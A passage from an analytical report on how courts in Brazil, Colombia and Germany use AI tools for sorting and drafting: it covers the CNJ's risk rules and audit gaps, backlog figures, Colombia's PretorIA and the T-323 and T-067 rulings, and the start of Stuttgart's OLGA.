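Depieri and Meier read the notice as an attempt to shift responsibility to the tool. A kinder reading is that it is an honest warning, since judgments written without AI contain errors too. Still, it is a poor excuse for errors that a proper review would have caught. However new the technology is, a judge can rule out invented rulings by looking up every one cited.

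A month before the judgment, the CNJ had approved national rules, not yet in force, that allow AI to write drafts but say judges must interpret, verify and revise them. According to Itabira Online, the rules keep the judge "fully responsible" for the decision and the information in it. On that principle, the judge is responsible for the errors whether or not the judgment carries a notice.

However, someone has to find an error before anyone can be held responsible for it, and that is often the losing party. A notice that AI was used at least gives the parties a reason to check the citations and names. According to Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, judges do not have to tell the parties about AI use, although courts must log it internally. Madeira Dezem would make disclosure compulsory.

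Without a notice that AI was used, parties can mostly only guess. In early 2025, a lawyer in São Paulo asked the state court to annul a decision because ChatGPT had rated the probability that an AI wrote some or all of it as "medium to large". The court found the evidence insufficient, which seems right, because a chatbot's estimate of whether AI wrote a text is weak evidence. A party can usually make a better argument by pointing to an error in the decision, such as a precedent that doesn't exist or a witness nobody called, without having to prove where the error came from.

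### Did AI reduce the backlog?

Brazil's backlog appears to have shrunk as these tools spread. The Brazilian Report put it at 82.6 million cases in 2023, when the courts were using at least 66 AI systems. Depieri and Meier give about 79 million for mid-2025, and Ferrari (2025), in *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI*, gives 80 million. Edson Fachin, president of both the Supreme Court and the CNJ, gave the latest figure, reported in Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026).

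| Date | Pending cases | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 82.6 million | The Brazilian Report |
| Mid-2025 | About 79 million | Depieri and Meier |
| December 2025 | 80 million | Ferrari |
| June 2026 | 75 million | Brasil 247 |

Some of these figures are rounded, and they may not all cover the same cases. For example, one source may include cases on hold until a higher court rules, and another may not. Taken at face value, the figures show that the backlog fell by 7.6 million cases, or about 9%, in roughly three years.

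Brazilian courts received more than 15 million new cases in the first half of 2025, or about 30 million a year if that rate held. To reduce the backlog by the amount in the table, they would have to close about 32.5 million a year, roughly 8% more than they received. AI could account for that gap, but so could extra judges or a bulk dismissal of dormant cases.

The timing is only modest evidence that the drafting tools caused the fall. MARIA was introduced in December 2024, and the CNJ announced APOIA's availability to all courts in May 2025, so neither can explain a fall before then. Depieri and Meier cite research finding that courts had abandoned more than 65% of their recorded AI projects by the end of 2023.

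The number of closed cases also doesn't show how well they were decided. The 969 decisions in Balsas would have looked excellent in a table of closures, but those with invented precedents may lead to appeals, which create more work. Researchers could estimate how much AI contributes by comparing courts that received a tool early with similar courts that received it later, counting appeals and reversals as well as closures.

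Lawyers use AI too, and it makes lawsuits cheaper to file. Chambers' *The AI Arms Race in the Courts* describes how an airline passenger's ticket data become a claim, and then a filed case, within minutes. Brazil has far more passenger lawsuits against airlines than other countries typically do. Some of these are surely good claims that people would once have dropped because of the cost. But courts also have to handle the weak ones, and Ferrari reports settlement rates below 8%.

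AI can speed up every judge and still leave the backlog unchanged if it also speeds up filing. As an illustration, if AI cuts the time a judge needs per case by 20%, the judge can close 25% more cases in the same hours, but a 25% rise in filings would use up that gain. How much of the growth in Brazilian filings comes from AI is unknown. The courts are also using AI on the filings themselves. APOIA can look for repetitive and abusive lawsuits, and Fachin expects the technology to help identify abuses of procedure.

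Judges do not seem to feel much relief yet. In a survey reported in Linkezine's *Sobrecarga é o maior desafio do Judiciário para 96% dos juízes brasileiros* (2026), 96% named overload as one of the judiciary's main challenges.

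## Brazil's national rules for court AI and how they are enforced

The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which investigated the judge in Balsas, also writes the rules on AI for Brazil's courts. It issued its first rules in 2020, two years after Victor came into use, and replaced them in 2025. The current rules include most of the safeguards a critic of court AI might ask for, including a public register, banned uses, audits and a duty to withdraw biased tools. There is little evidence that anyone has used these powers.

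The council has no authority over the Supreme Court, as the preamble to its *Resolução nº 332, de 21 de agosto de 2020* (2020) states, so its rules do not apply to Victor, VitorIA and MARIA, which that court runs. They do cover Athos at the Superior Court of Justice and the tools of state, federal and labour courts. The council also supplies AI to other courts through APOIA, so it may have to police its own software.

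### The 2020 rules

Resolution 332 required courts to inform the council whenever they researched, developed or used an AI model. They also had to deposit the model on Sinapses, the council's platform for storing, testing, training, distributing and auditing models. Before using a model, a court had to check whether prejudice had influenced its development. If it found a bias that it couldn't remove, it had to stop using the model and record why. Anyone who broke the rules faced an investigation and possibly punishment.

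The CNJ already treated sorting as fairly harmless. The resolution discouraged AI in criminal cases, especially for predicting decisions, but exempted software that classifies and sorts case files to manage a caseload.

These rules did not provide for AI that writes decisions. When someone challenged judges' use of ChatGPT in 2023, the council rejected the challenge and noted that a working group on the subject already existed (CNJ, *Procedimento de Controle Administrativo 0000416-89.2023.2.00.0000*). After public hearings in September 2024, the council approved new rules in February 2025.

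### Registration, bans and risk classes

The CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) has 47 articles and an annex of risk classes. The CNJ published it in the official journal on 14 March 2025. It took effect 120 days after publication, and courts had until mid-March 2026, 12 months after publication, to adapt the tools they already used.

The resolution bans four kinds of software outright:

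- tools whose results people cannot review or change
- tools that assess people's character or behaviour to predict crime, as a basis for judicial decisions, or that profile people to support labour rulings
- tools that rank people by behaviour, social situation or personality to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are
- tools that recognise emotions from biometric patterns

The wording of these bans leaves gaps. Depieri and Meier describe tools under development that they consider excessively risky. One, at the state court of Ceará, would use a risk questionnaire and past court data to predict whether a woman who has suffered domestic violence will suffer it again. They found no public information on its accuracy or on safeguards against bias. The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions that support the reasoning of a decision. If the court used the score only to choose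 which files a judge reads first, it could argue that the ban does not apply. Another tool, at the state court of Rondônia, would analyse sentiment in the speech or text of settlement talks. The ban on emotion recognition might cover the voice analysis, but probably not the text analysis.

Tools that are not banned are either high-risk or low-risk. High-risk tools include those that profile behaviour, weigh evidence, interpret facts as crimes or conclude how a law or precedent applies to particular facts. Low-risk tools include those that sort, summarise, transcribe, find relevant precedents or draft text on a judge's instructions. The court that builds or buys a tool chooses its class, which determines most of the obligations that follow.

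| | Low-risk tool | High-risk tool |
|---|---|---|
| Registration on Sinapses | Before use, with basic details | Before development starts, with updates for each new phase or major version |
| Routine checks | Periodic monitoring and review | Regular audits and continuous monitoring |
| Impact assessment | Only if the national AI committee orders one | Always, with published conclusions |
| Private or external generative AI | Allowed under conditions | Banned |

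The CNJ also no longer requires courts to deposit code and data in Sinapses if a licence restricts sharing. Courts can instead list the systems, versions and suppliers they use. This is realistic because no court could hand over Google's Gemini, but inspectors can't test a model using only its catalogue entry.

### Audits, suspensions and the national committee

A court that finds discriminatory bias in a tool, or a conflict with the resolution's principles, has to correct it. The court can suspend the tool immediately, and must withdraw it permanently if it cannot remove the bias. The rules set no limit on ordinary errors. A classifier that missed 30% of urgent cases, evenly across all groups, would not be discriminatory. It would arguably breach the principle of reliability, but the resolution does not define how reliable a tool must be. Fonseca (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI Governance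 in the Brazilian Judiciary*, also criticises the lack of standard measures for impact, explainability and reducing bias.

Courts must report incidents that harm a system's operation, data security or the service within 72 hours of identifying them. This deadline suits data leaks and crashes, which people soon notice, but it doesn't start if a sorting tool leaves an urgent case in the ordinary pile and nobody notices.

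The National Committee on Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary supervises all this. It writes the audit protocol, can order audits and can change a tool's risk class. The CNJ also asks it to ensure, "whenever possible", that every system is audited before use and periodically afterwards. The bar association, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society have seats on the committee but no votes. The only amendment so far, the CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026), raises the number of council members on the committee from two to three and reserves one of their seats for the member responsible for personal data, but does not change the duties of courts and judges.

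The committee can lower a tool's risk class more easily than it can raise it. The CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026), which contains the committee's internal rules, requires an absolute majority of all voting members to raise the class, but only a simple majority of those present to lower it. The committee appears to have 11 voting members, so raising a class would take six votes, while four would be enough to lower one at a meeting of six members. The stricter threshold for raising a class protects the autonomy of courts, which the 2025 resolution stresses repeatedly, but it also makes it harder to correct a court that has put its own tool in too low a class.

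If there are signs that a tool violates fundamental rights, the bar association and prosecutors can see its impact assessment and ask the committee for an audit. The committee's president, acting alone, cannot dismiss their request. Low-risk tools, though, usually have no impact assessment.

Resolution 615 dropped the threat of punishment. The committee monitors breaches "without disciplinary character" and can refer them to the body with authority to act. Fonseca counts the lack of clear sanctions among the main gaps. The softer approach has some merit, because the committee depends on courts to report their own incidents, and courts that feared punishment might report fewer. Judges also remain subject to ordinary discipline, as the Balsas investigation showed. Fonseca also objects that courts can decide whether to have external audits, but the resolution at least gives the committee the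 legal power to order them too.

### Is sorting really low-risk?

The annex treats classifying and grouping cases as low-risk if a responsible human supervises the work. This is reasonable because staff can easily change a label, and a label leaves the legal decision open. Clerks and trainees used to do this work, and nobody assessed its impact on fundamental rights. People are also well suited to checking such suggestions, as Belli and colleagues argue.

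*Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), the CNJ's survey of 51 courts, found that a shortage of specialised staff was among the greatest challenges. If every tool that grouped similar tax cases needed a full impact assessment, those specialists would have less time to assess software that weighs evidence.

Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the council member who supervised the new rules, promised that "nobody will be judged by a robot", according to Tribuna de Minas. But a judge can make every decision personally after software has determined which cases arrive first and which facts stand out, so the promise leaves open Barboza and Buss's question of who decides what the judge sees. Fonseca similarly argues that the risk classes understate how much auxiliary services contribute to decisions. Rio de Janeiro's judicial school tries to limit this influence in a manual published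 in November 2026. Queiroz reports that the school asks judges to preserve the sources, identify contradictory information and check the AI's results.

The CNJ lists summaries under the same low-risk item as sorting, but the low-risk label is harder to defend for summaries. Belli and colleagues argue that a summary can be a problem even if it contains no mistakes, because all the facts matter to a judge's own assessment. The CNJ also counts preparing for a high-risk task as low-risk. Weighing evidence is high-risk, for example, but a court could argue that software that selects which passages of testimony a judge should read is only preparing for that task.

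The line between the two classes can also depend on how people use a tool. A tool that finds a relevant precedent is low-risk, while one that concludes that the precedent applies is high-risk. Suppose a state court had a tool like Victor, which suggests a theme for each appeal. The theme is only a suggestion if the clerk compares it with the appeal. If the clerk accepts every theme without checking, the software has in effect decided that the precedent applies, although its code and risk class haven't changed.

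This makes the argument for the low-risk class somewhat circular. Sorting is classed as low-risk because a human supervises it, and that classification puts less pressure on courts to test whether the supervision works. A random audit of cases the tool did not flag would test the supervision with far fewer resources than a full impact assessment.

The classes also take little account of the harm a missed case could cause. Sorting covers both a tool that groups airline claims and one that picks out urgent requests for medicine. If the first tool misses a claim, a passenger's compensation may be delayed by some months, but a patient may not be able to wait that long for medicine. The committee could treat these tools differently without new legislation. When it revises the annex, it has to consider harm that is hard to reverse, effects on vulnerable people and software that automatically moves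 cases along. On those criteria, it could put tools that select urgent cases in the high-risk class and leave the grouping of repetitive claims where it is.

### The judge's responsibility and the internal log

The rule that judges remain fully responsible for their decisions is better suited to drafted judgments than to sorting errors. For sorting, the annex requires only a "responsible human", who may be a clerk. If a tool sends an urgent case to the wrong queue and no judge sees it for months, no judge has made a decision to answer for, and the resolution does not make clear who is responsible for the delay.

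Judges and staff may use private chatbots if their court offers no AI system made for judicial work. They must have training and tell the court, and they may not enter confidential material unless they anonymise or otherwise protect it. They may not use private tools for high-risk tasks. Under the CNJ's risk classes, a judge may ask a chatbot to draft a ruling along lines the judge has already set, but asking it whether a precedent applies to the facts appears to be forbidden. Both requests can produce much the same text, so an auditor could tell them apart only if the court had kept the judge's instructions to the chatbot as well as a note that someone used AI.

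Judges need not say in a ruling that they used generative AI, but courts must log its use internally and automatically. Courts must also tell the public in plain language that they use AI in their services, for instance through notices and guides. Litigants cannot learn from a general notice whether software sorted their own case.

Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to council data reported by Veja on 2 December 2026. The figure may cover all judges or only those who use AI. If it covers all judges and half of them use AI, about 11% of users disclose it systematically. Disclosure is voluntary, so the low rate does not show that judges are breaking the rules. But because parties seldom learn about AI use from the ruling, outside checks depend heavily on the logs.

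### How many tools, and how many survived

The council has surveyed courts about their AI projects since 2020. In 2023, 62 of the country's 91 courts declared a total of 140 projects, according to Depieri and Meier. Of these, 63 were in use or in development, and 77 were at the planning or initial stage. The CNJ's *Pesquisa Uso de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (2024) lists 68 projects in state courts, 23 in electoral courts and 20 in labour courts.

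The CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) counted 157 projects in 43 courts as of November 2025. It covered only state, labour and federal courts, whereas the 2023 total of 140 included 23 electoral projects. Without those, the total rose from 117 to 157, an increase of at least a third if both surveys defined a project in the same way. Camargo (2026), in *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos*, reports that 94% of judicial bodies were using AI by July 2026.

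The research cited by Depieri and Meier found that courts had abandoned over 65% of recorded projects by the end of 2023, and that the number recorded had risen by 238% since 2021. The 65% figure is hard to reconcile with the survey. If courts had retired 65% of the survey's 140 projects, only 49 would have remained, fewer than the 63 in use or development. The two sets of figures probably come from different lists.

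Depieri and Meier see the high failure rate as a sign that courts struggle to sustain such technology, and courts themselves complain of a lack of money, hardware and specialists. Some of the retired tools may have been inaccurate or biased, but the total doesn't distinguish them from a project that ends because its only programmer leaves, so it doesn't show that the rules were working.

Depieri and Meier report a separate analysis in which Caballero, Meier and colleagues (2024) rated the risk of every AI tool on the 2023 Sinapses panel. They rated 65% as low-risk and almost 30% as high-risk, and considered a few too risky to allow. They used a draft of Resolution 615, so the shares might differ somewhat under the final text. The ratings are still a useful benchmark, because courts now classify their own tools and have an incentive to choose the class with less paperwork. If courts put far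 fewer than 30% of their tools in the high-risk class, the committee should ask why.

### The March 2026 deadline

The best evidence on compliance comes from answers the CNJ collected from 51 courts between 6 and 18 November 2025, four months before the deadline. The table converts the CNJ's percentages into numbers of courts.

| What the court had | Yes | Partly or in progress | No | Not applicable or no answer |
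|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic log of generative AI in decisions | 16 | 4 | 13 | 18 |
| Auditable log of AI operations | 21 | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| Regular statistics on AI use | 14 | 26 | 11 | 0 |
| AI committee | 26 | 0 | 24 | 1 |
| Guidance on personal use of generative AI | 15 | 12 | 23 | 1 |

Of the 51 courts, 18 said the question about generative AI did not apply to them. Of the other 33, 16 had the required log. Some of the 18 may also have had something to log, because judges can use a chatbot without any official project. In 12 of the 51 courts, people mainly used personal accounts, half of them free ones.

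These are the courts' own descriptions, and IT staff gave 78% of the answers. IT staff would know whether a log exists but may not know whether anyone reads it. The courts rated errors in AI-generated content as a very high concern but inadequate human supervision as only a moderate one, although the rules rely on supervision to catch those errors.

To meet the deadline, 17 of the 33 courts had to introduce or finish a log in about four months. No known later count shows how many did. If the assistant in Minas Gerais who told Galf about unreported private tools was right, at least one office was still breaking the rules in June 2026, three months after the deadline. The committee was late too, since its internal rules date from 23 April 2026, more than a month after the courts' deadline.

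As of early December 2026, there are no known published audits of individual court tools under the 2025 rules, and no known cases of the committee raising a tool's risk class or a court suspending a tool for bias. Courts may have withdrawn tools quietly, but official actions should appear in public records. The CNJ requires a public technical report for every reclassification and a public list of AI tools that shows any suspensions. The committee must publish audit results in an annual report.

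Before the new rules, courts put little emphasis on openness. Fonseca analysed the 2023 survey's answers on responsible AI for the 140 models. The answers mentioned making users more aware of AI for 73% of the models and training for 64%. They mentioned publishing the source code and explaining the system's functions for only 18%, and sharing models and training data for 2%. Training may help a clerk spot a wrong label, but outsiders need access to the tool or its records to find out how many wrong labels clerks miss. *A transparência no uso de IA generativa pelo Judiciário* (Brochado and Soares, 2026) links impact assessment to the limits of judicial self-regulation. Those limits are especially clear with APOIA, because the council wrote the rules and supplies the tool, and the council's members, auxiliary judges and staff can vote on the tool's risk class.

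## Colombia's Constitutional Court: choosing which rights cases to review

Like Brazil's CNJ, Colombia's Constitutional Court both runs court software and makes rules that apply to it. Its tool, PretorIA, helps staff search the rulings that judges across the country send in. Two of the court's judgments now guide how judges may use AI and what public bodies must disclose about their software. The court reviews only a tiny share of the cases it receives, and the rest usually end there, whereas in Brazil an appeal that Victor matches to a theme still gets an answer from some court.

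### More than 600,000 files, 404 rulings

Anyone in Colombia can file a tutela with any judge to protect a fundamental right. The judge has ten days to decide and must put the case ahead of almost all other work. People can use a tutela only if they have no other legal remedy, or temporarily to prevent irreparable harm. The losing side can appeal once, and then the file goes to the Constitutional Court even if nobody asks for a review.

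*PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases* (Saavedra and Upegui, 2021), a report from the Colombian research centre Dejusticia, traces this arrangement to the constitution, which gives the court the task of reviewing tutela rulings. Colombia has no lower constitutional courts, so judges of every kind decide these cases. The court uses the few cases it selects to settle what each right means.

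The court received 620,242 files in 2019, or about 12,000 a week. That year it issued 404 rulings in tutela cases, one for every 1,535 files, although some rulings cover several cases. Universidad del Rosario (2026), which helped set up PretorIA, cites the court president's figure of up to 5,000 files a day in early 2026. According to the University of Oxford's *Colombia* (2026), PretorIA processes about 4,500 files a day. If that means working days, the total is 22,500 a week, nearly twice the 2019 figure.

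Universidad del Rosario compares 160 files a day in the tutela's early years with 2,400 in 2019, a fifteenfold increase. But the first number seems to be an average over every day of the year and the second over working days only, which would exaggerate the growth. The annual caseload grew roughly elevenfold, from about 57,800 to 620,242.

By law, two of the court's justices select cases from these files "with no express grounds and at their sole discretion". Nobody has a right to have their case selected or to appeal a refusal.

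### Who read the files before the software

Law students called *judicantes* did much of the first reading. For files that might deserve review, they filled in a standard summary with the facts, the earlier decisions, the legal issue and their own conclusion. A unit with one member from each of the nine justices' offices supervised them.

Each month the court draws two justices by lot to form a Selection Chamber. The chamber considers only files that the unit or one of the two justices has preselected, that a citizen has asked it to review, or that an authority has asked it to reconsider. The court's rules suggest reasons for choosing a case, such as a new legal question, a conflict with the court's precedents or the urgent need to protect someone. The chamber must name its criteria for the cases it selects but need not explain why it left out the others. The court adopted these rules in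 2015, after allegations that a justice had taken bribes to influence the selection.

So even without software, a grave case could disappear because one student found it unremarkable.

### From Prometea to PretorIA

The idea came from Argentina, where the public prosecutor's office of the city of Buenos Aires began using a system called Prometea in September 2017. Prometea finds documents. Its predictive module also compares a new case with earlier ones, proposes the same solution and can draft a legal opinion for the prosecutor to sign. Juan Corvalán, a prosecutor who also directs an AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, presented the system in Bogotá in September 2018. When he heard about the stacks of tutela files in the Constitutional Court's hallways, he asked to see them.

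The laboratory ran a proof of concept at the court from November 2018 to January 2019. The court's own list of results is mostly difficulties, including poor data capture, trouble processing natural language and variables that might introduce bias. Universidad del Rosario promoted the project much more confidently, inviting people to see the first AI system for justice at the Constitutional Court, and many assumed that the court had already installed it.

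The justices wanted to look at alternatives first. Five teams were invited to submit proposals, and the Buenos Aires laboratory won. A group of companies and the Bogotá Chamber of Commerce funded the work through Universidad del Rosario, so the court paid nothing for development. According to Saavedra and Upegui, the funders had no say in the design.

Work on a new tool, PretorIA, began in October 2019. Court staff defined its categories, starting with cases on the right to health, and dropped Prometea's predictions. The full court approved PretorIA in July 2020, and over the next three months the laboratory taught the court's team of two computer scientists and two statisticians how to write the tool's rules. In December 2020 the team was still deciding which categories to put into use and did not expect to deploy the tool before 2021, although the University of Oxford dates it to 2020.

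### The two-minute claim

The laboratory's website said that PretorIA had read 2,016 rulings and suggested 32 priority cases in under two minutes, and that a person would have needed 96 working days to do the same. But PretorIA does not suggest cases. Saavedra and Upegui trace the numbers to the proof of concept with Prometea, and the laboratory had probably just changed the name on an old page.

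The claim compares the software's running time with an estimate of human reading time. Ninety-six days for 2,016 rulings is 21 a day, or about 23 minutes each in an eight-hour day. That is a believable pace for careful reading, but the comparison leaves out the time people would need to check the 32 suggestions. A program that picked 32 rulings at random would have been just as fast, so the comparison also doesn't show how many urgent cases were among the other 1,984.

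The University of Oxford repeats the claim as if it described current practice at the court, and adds that Prometea identifies relevant cases with 96% accuracy. But if 32 of 2,016 rulings were urgent, a tool that flagged nothing would be 98.4% accurate. According to the same Oxford page, people still review each case individually, which they could not do for thousands of files in two minutes.

Universidad del Rosario cites a 2020 study by the Inter-American Development Bank in which Prometea, used in Argentina, cut the time to produce a procurement document from 90 minutes to one, and a request to send a case to trial from 167 days to 38. These are before-and-after times for producing documents, and PretorIA doesn't write any, so they can't show how well or how fast it helps people choose among rulings.

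### Labels, searches and counts

PretorIA collects the rulings and extracts their text, using character recognition for those that arrive on paper. Its classifier then checks each text against the court's categories and saves the labels in a database. Staff can search by label or by word, see a list of the categories in a ruling, and count how often each category occurs. The court calls the category lists summaries, but they contain no narrative text.

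The classifier applies rules that people wrote. The court's team told Saavedra and Upegui that a rule looks for patterns and relationships between them, such as one expression appearing with a second but without a third. At least the version they examined used no machine learning. Staff can therefore read a rule, see why a ruling received a label and correct the rule if it is wrong, which is far harder with a model trained on examples.

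But a rule finds only what its author expected. For example, a rule for refused medical transport might search for "transport" near "treatment" and a word for refusal. It would miss a ruling that describes a mother who walks her son to therapy because her insurer won't pay the fare. Rules are hardest to write for new kinds of problem, yet a new subject is one of the court's reasons for selecting a case.

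PretorIA reads what judges wrote, mainly their first-instance rulings. If a judge left the most alarming fact out of the ruling, the tool cannot find it, even if the claimant put it in the first line of the petition.

### Tests and current use

Court staff tested PretorIA by labelling about 2,500 rulings by hand and comparing their labels with the tool's. They planned to label new rulings periodically to measure the tool and update the categories. This is a good design, especially because the language of rulings changes. The results do not appear to be public. If the staff also used the 2,500 rulings to write the rules, the tool would do better on them than on new ones, so the later rulings would be a fairer test.

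According to the University of Oxford, PretorIA now works as a search engine alongside the traditional case-by-case review, and people still select the cases. Erick Rincón Cárdenas, the law dean at Universidad del Rosario, says instead that PretorIA selects cases according to the judge's criteria but only supports an administrative procedure. Both claims are doubtful, because the tool could not select cases when the court took it over, and the court treats selection as a judicial act.

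Fifty people working eight hours a day would have just over five minutes for each of 4,500 daily files, close to the six minutes Tickell estimated for Strasbourg's single judges. In 2020 the court said it did not plan to reduce the number of law students. That was sensible, because the students are the main protection against a missing label.

An override rate would not help much here, because PretorIA makes no recommendations for staff to reject. Staff could count the labels they correct, but they would mostly notice errors in files they had already opened.

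### When nobody flags a grave case

The worst error in this process is for a serious case to get no useful label, appear in no one's search and never reach the two justices. If students do read every file, a missing label does little harm. But as searches become the normal way to find cases, students may read the files that searches don't return less carefully, much as a Brazilian clerk might come to trust a blank field.

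Saavedra and Upegui saw no direct effect on rights from PretorIA, partly because nobody has a right to have their case selected and every claimant has already had access to a judge and an appeal. That is legally correct, but claimants whose cases are not selected can still lose a lot in practice. For example, the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), best known for what it says about ChatGPT, concerned a mother in extreme poverty who filed a tutela for her autistic son. His health insurer charged fees for his care and had not agreed to pay for transport. Two judges ruled in her favour, but only the Constitutional Court noticed that their orders covered transport to therapy but not to specialist appointments and tests, and that the insurer had not told clinics to stop charging the fees. It ordered the insurer to fix both problems.

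A hurried reader could easily have put that file aside, because the claimant had already won twice.

### What re-reading 300 rulings could establish

To find out how often this happens, the court could draw 300 files at random each month from those that staff had not put forward, and have experienced lawyers read them in full without seeing PretorIA's labels.

Suppose they find no grave case. The miss rate, which is the share of unflagged files that should have been flagged, could still be above zero. If it were 1%, each file would have a 99% chance of being fine, and the chance that all 300 were fine would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. A clean result would be unlikely if the rate were 1% or higher. Statisticians use a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three. When a random sample contains no errors, three divided by the sample size is roughly the highest error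 rate still plausible at 95% confidence.

Even one percent could mean 120 missed cases in a week with 12,000 unflagged files. The table gives the upper limit for other results.

| Files re-read | Misses found | Highest plausible miss rate | Missed cases in 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 120 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | About 190 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | 36 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 12 |

These are upper limits, and the real number could be far lower. But recall could be poor even if a sample of 300 contains no missed grave cases. If staff picked out 80 grave cases in a week and missed 120, their recall would be only 40%.

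The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every grave case they read. If they overlook one in five, the limit for a clean sample of 300 rises from 1% to 1.25%. Because the justices have so much discretion, lawyers may also disagree about which cases are grave. The court could have several people read each file separately, as the researchers in Los Angeles did, and count a miss only when most of them agree.

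At 23 minutes per file, one reader would need about 115 hours to check 300 files, which is less than a month's work. Ten monthly samples would total 3,000 files. If they contained no misses and the process had not changed over those months, the upper limit on the miss rate would fall to 0.1%. The court could learn more from the same effort by drawing extra files from areas where delay is dangerous, such as refused medical treatment, and reporting those results separately.

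As of early December 2026, the court has no known published audit of this kind. The periodic hand-labelling comes closest, but it tests only whether the labels are right, and a correctly labelled file can still go unread.

### Ways to rescue a missed case

A claimant has a set period in which to ask the Selection Chamber to consider the case. The request takes the file to the chamber even if no student put it forward, so it is a safeguard against a missed label. It works best for people who know about the procedure and watch for the dates. It can't work for everyone, because if every claimant asked, the two justices would again face the full caseload.

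If the chamber leaves a case out, certain authorities have 15 calendar days to ask it to reconsider, a request that Colombian law calls insistence. They are the court's own justices, the Procuraduría (an office that supervises public officials), the ombudsman and the state's legal defence agency. Claimants cannot insist themselves, but the Corte Suprema de Justicia (2026) noted in a March bulletin that they can ask an authority to do so.

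The authorities that can insist on review do not all have the same interests. In one case selected in August 2020, the legal defence agency insisted on review for the state pension administrator, which had a dispute with another court. A patient in conflict with a public hospital would probably have to rely on the ombudsman or a justice.

Insistence also leaves a public record, because the court's selection orders name the authority that insisted. Researchers could count the cases that the chamber first left out and later accepted. The justices would have read and reconsidered some of these, but others might be cases that staff had never put forward. The count would still leave out every missed case in which no authority insisted.

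### T-323: deciding before asking ChatGPT

In the autistic boy's case, the appeal judge used ChatGPT 3.5 to help write a ruling dated 30 January 2023. The Constitutional Court examined whether this violated due process, since there were doubts about whether a judge or a machine had decided the case. On 2 August 2024 it held that it did not. The judge had first stated a position, identified the applicable law and precedent, and concluded that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care. The judge then put questions to ChatGPT and copied its answers into the ruling.

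The Corte Constitucional also found that the judge had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility, although he or she had protected the family's privacy by keeping personal data out of the questions. The court set out twelve principles for judges and court staff, including human control, verification and not replacing human reasoning. It gave the judiciary's governing council four months to publish guidance, and the council adopted guidelines that December. According to the University of Oxford, the guidelines require people to verify AI output, disclose their use of AI and keep a detailed record. In Brazil, judges can choose whether to disclose that they used AI.

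The court relied on the order of the steps in the written judgment, which is weak evidence because a judge can consult a chatbot first and still write the ruling as if the conclusion came before it. A timestamped log would be better evidence. Many judicial staff may also not know how to check a chatbot's answers. In surveys reported by Universidad del Rosario, about a third had used AI tools for work, and 91% had received no formal training.

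Having justices decide before they consult the software cannot protect a case at the selection stage, because the software sorts the files before a justice sees them. The principles of human control and verification are more useful at that stage. But verifying a search properly requires checking some of the files it did not return, which a random audit would do.

### T-067: what the public can ask to see

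The Constitutional Court's *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025) concerned CoronApp, the government's pandemic app. In August 2020 Juan Carlos Upegui, who co-wrote the report on PretorIA, asked the National Digital Agency for the app's source code. The agency refused, citing users' privacy and copyright, and two lower courts agreed. On 26 February 2025 the Constitutional Court found that the refusal had violated the right of access to public information. It held that the authorities had not shown a present, probable and specific harm that outweighed the public benefit of disclosure, and that they could have protected users' data separately from the code.

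Summaries of the judgment give different impressions of what it requires. *Algorithmic transparency*, from the law firm OlarteMoure, reports that the court ordered the disclosure of one app's code, CoronApp's. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, describes a later directive requiring public bodies in general to provide either the code or an explanation of it. The court's reasoning fits this more flexible rule. It accepted that a meaningful explanation may sometimes be better than the full code, for instance to protect national security or trade secrets, but said that public bodies must start from maximum disclosure.

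The Procuraduría General de la Nación and the Defensoría del Pueblo issued that directive, *Estándares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado* (2025), on 30 September under the judgment's fourth order. The Procuraduría had earlier argued that the agency was right to withhold CoronApp's code. Public bodies now have to publish information about the algorithmic systems they use. The directive covers everyone bound by Colombia's 2014 transparency law, including the courts, so it should apply to PretorIA.

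The Constitutional Court said in 2020 that it would publish PretorIA's code and manuals once the tool was ready. Because people wrote the rules, the code would show which expressions lead to which label, and a health lawyer could spot common phrases that the rules leave out. The risk of lawyers exploiting the rules is also lower than usual, because the tool reads judges' rulings rather than claimants' petitions. But to learn how many grave cases the rules miss, the public would also need the results of the hand-labelling tests and of an audit of the files that nobody flagged.

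## Germany's diesel and air-passenger cases: sorting by criteria that judges set

Colombian court staff defined the categories that PretorIA looks for. At the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart, an appeal court in south-west Germany, the judges themselves chose which facts their software extracts and how it groups cases. They use the software, called OLGA (short for "Higher Regional Court assistant" in German), for appeals over diesel cars. The court has to deal with every one of these appeals, so none can be overlooked the way an unselected tutela file can. The greater danger is that a judge dismisses an appeal because the software misread a number.

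### More than 13,000 similar appeals

Buyers of diesel cars sued several manufacturers over software that allegedly kept nitrogen oxide emissions low only during official tests. Many of the cases ended up in Stuttgart, where major carmakers have their headquarters. The fullest account of how the court coped with them is *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal* (Spoenle, 2026), which was written from inside the project.

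Almost every lower-court ruling led to an appeal. In 2023 more than 13,000 diesel appeals were pending in Stuttgart, and hundreds more arrived each month. Germany had no class action that could have combined them. The court divided the appeals among four specialised panels. The state justice ministry reported in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Justiz* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2024) that each panel received over 3,000, far more than a civil panel would normally expect.

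The appeals looked alike because the law firms worked from standard forms, but they differed in facts that could affect the outcome, such as the engine type, the emissions standard and whether the car had been recalled. These facts could be anywhere in documents that often ran to more than 180 pages. Judges had to find them, work out which group of cases each appeal belonged to, and copy the details into a draft.

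### How OLGA sorts an appeal

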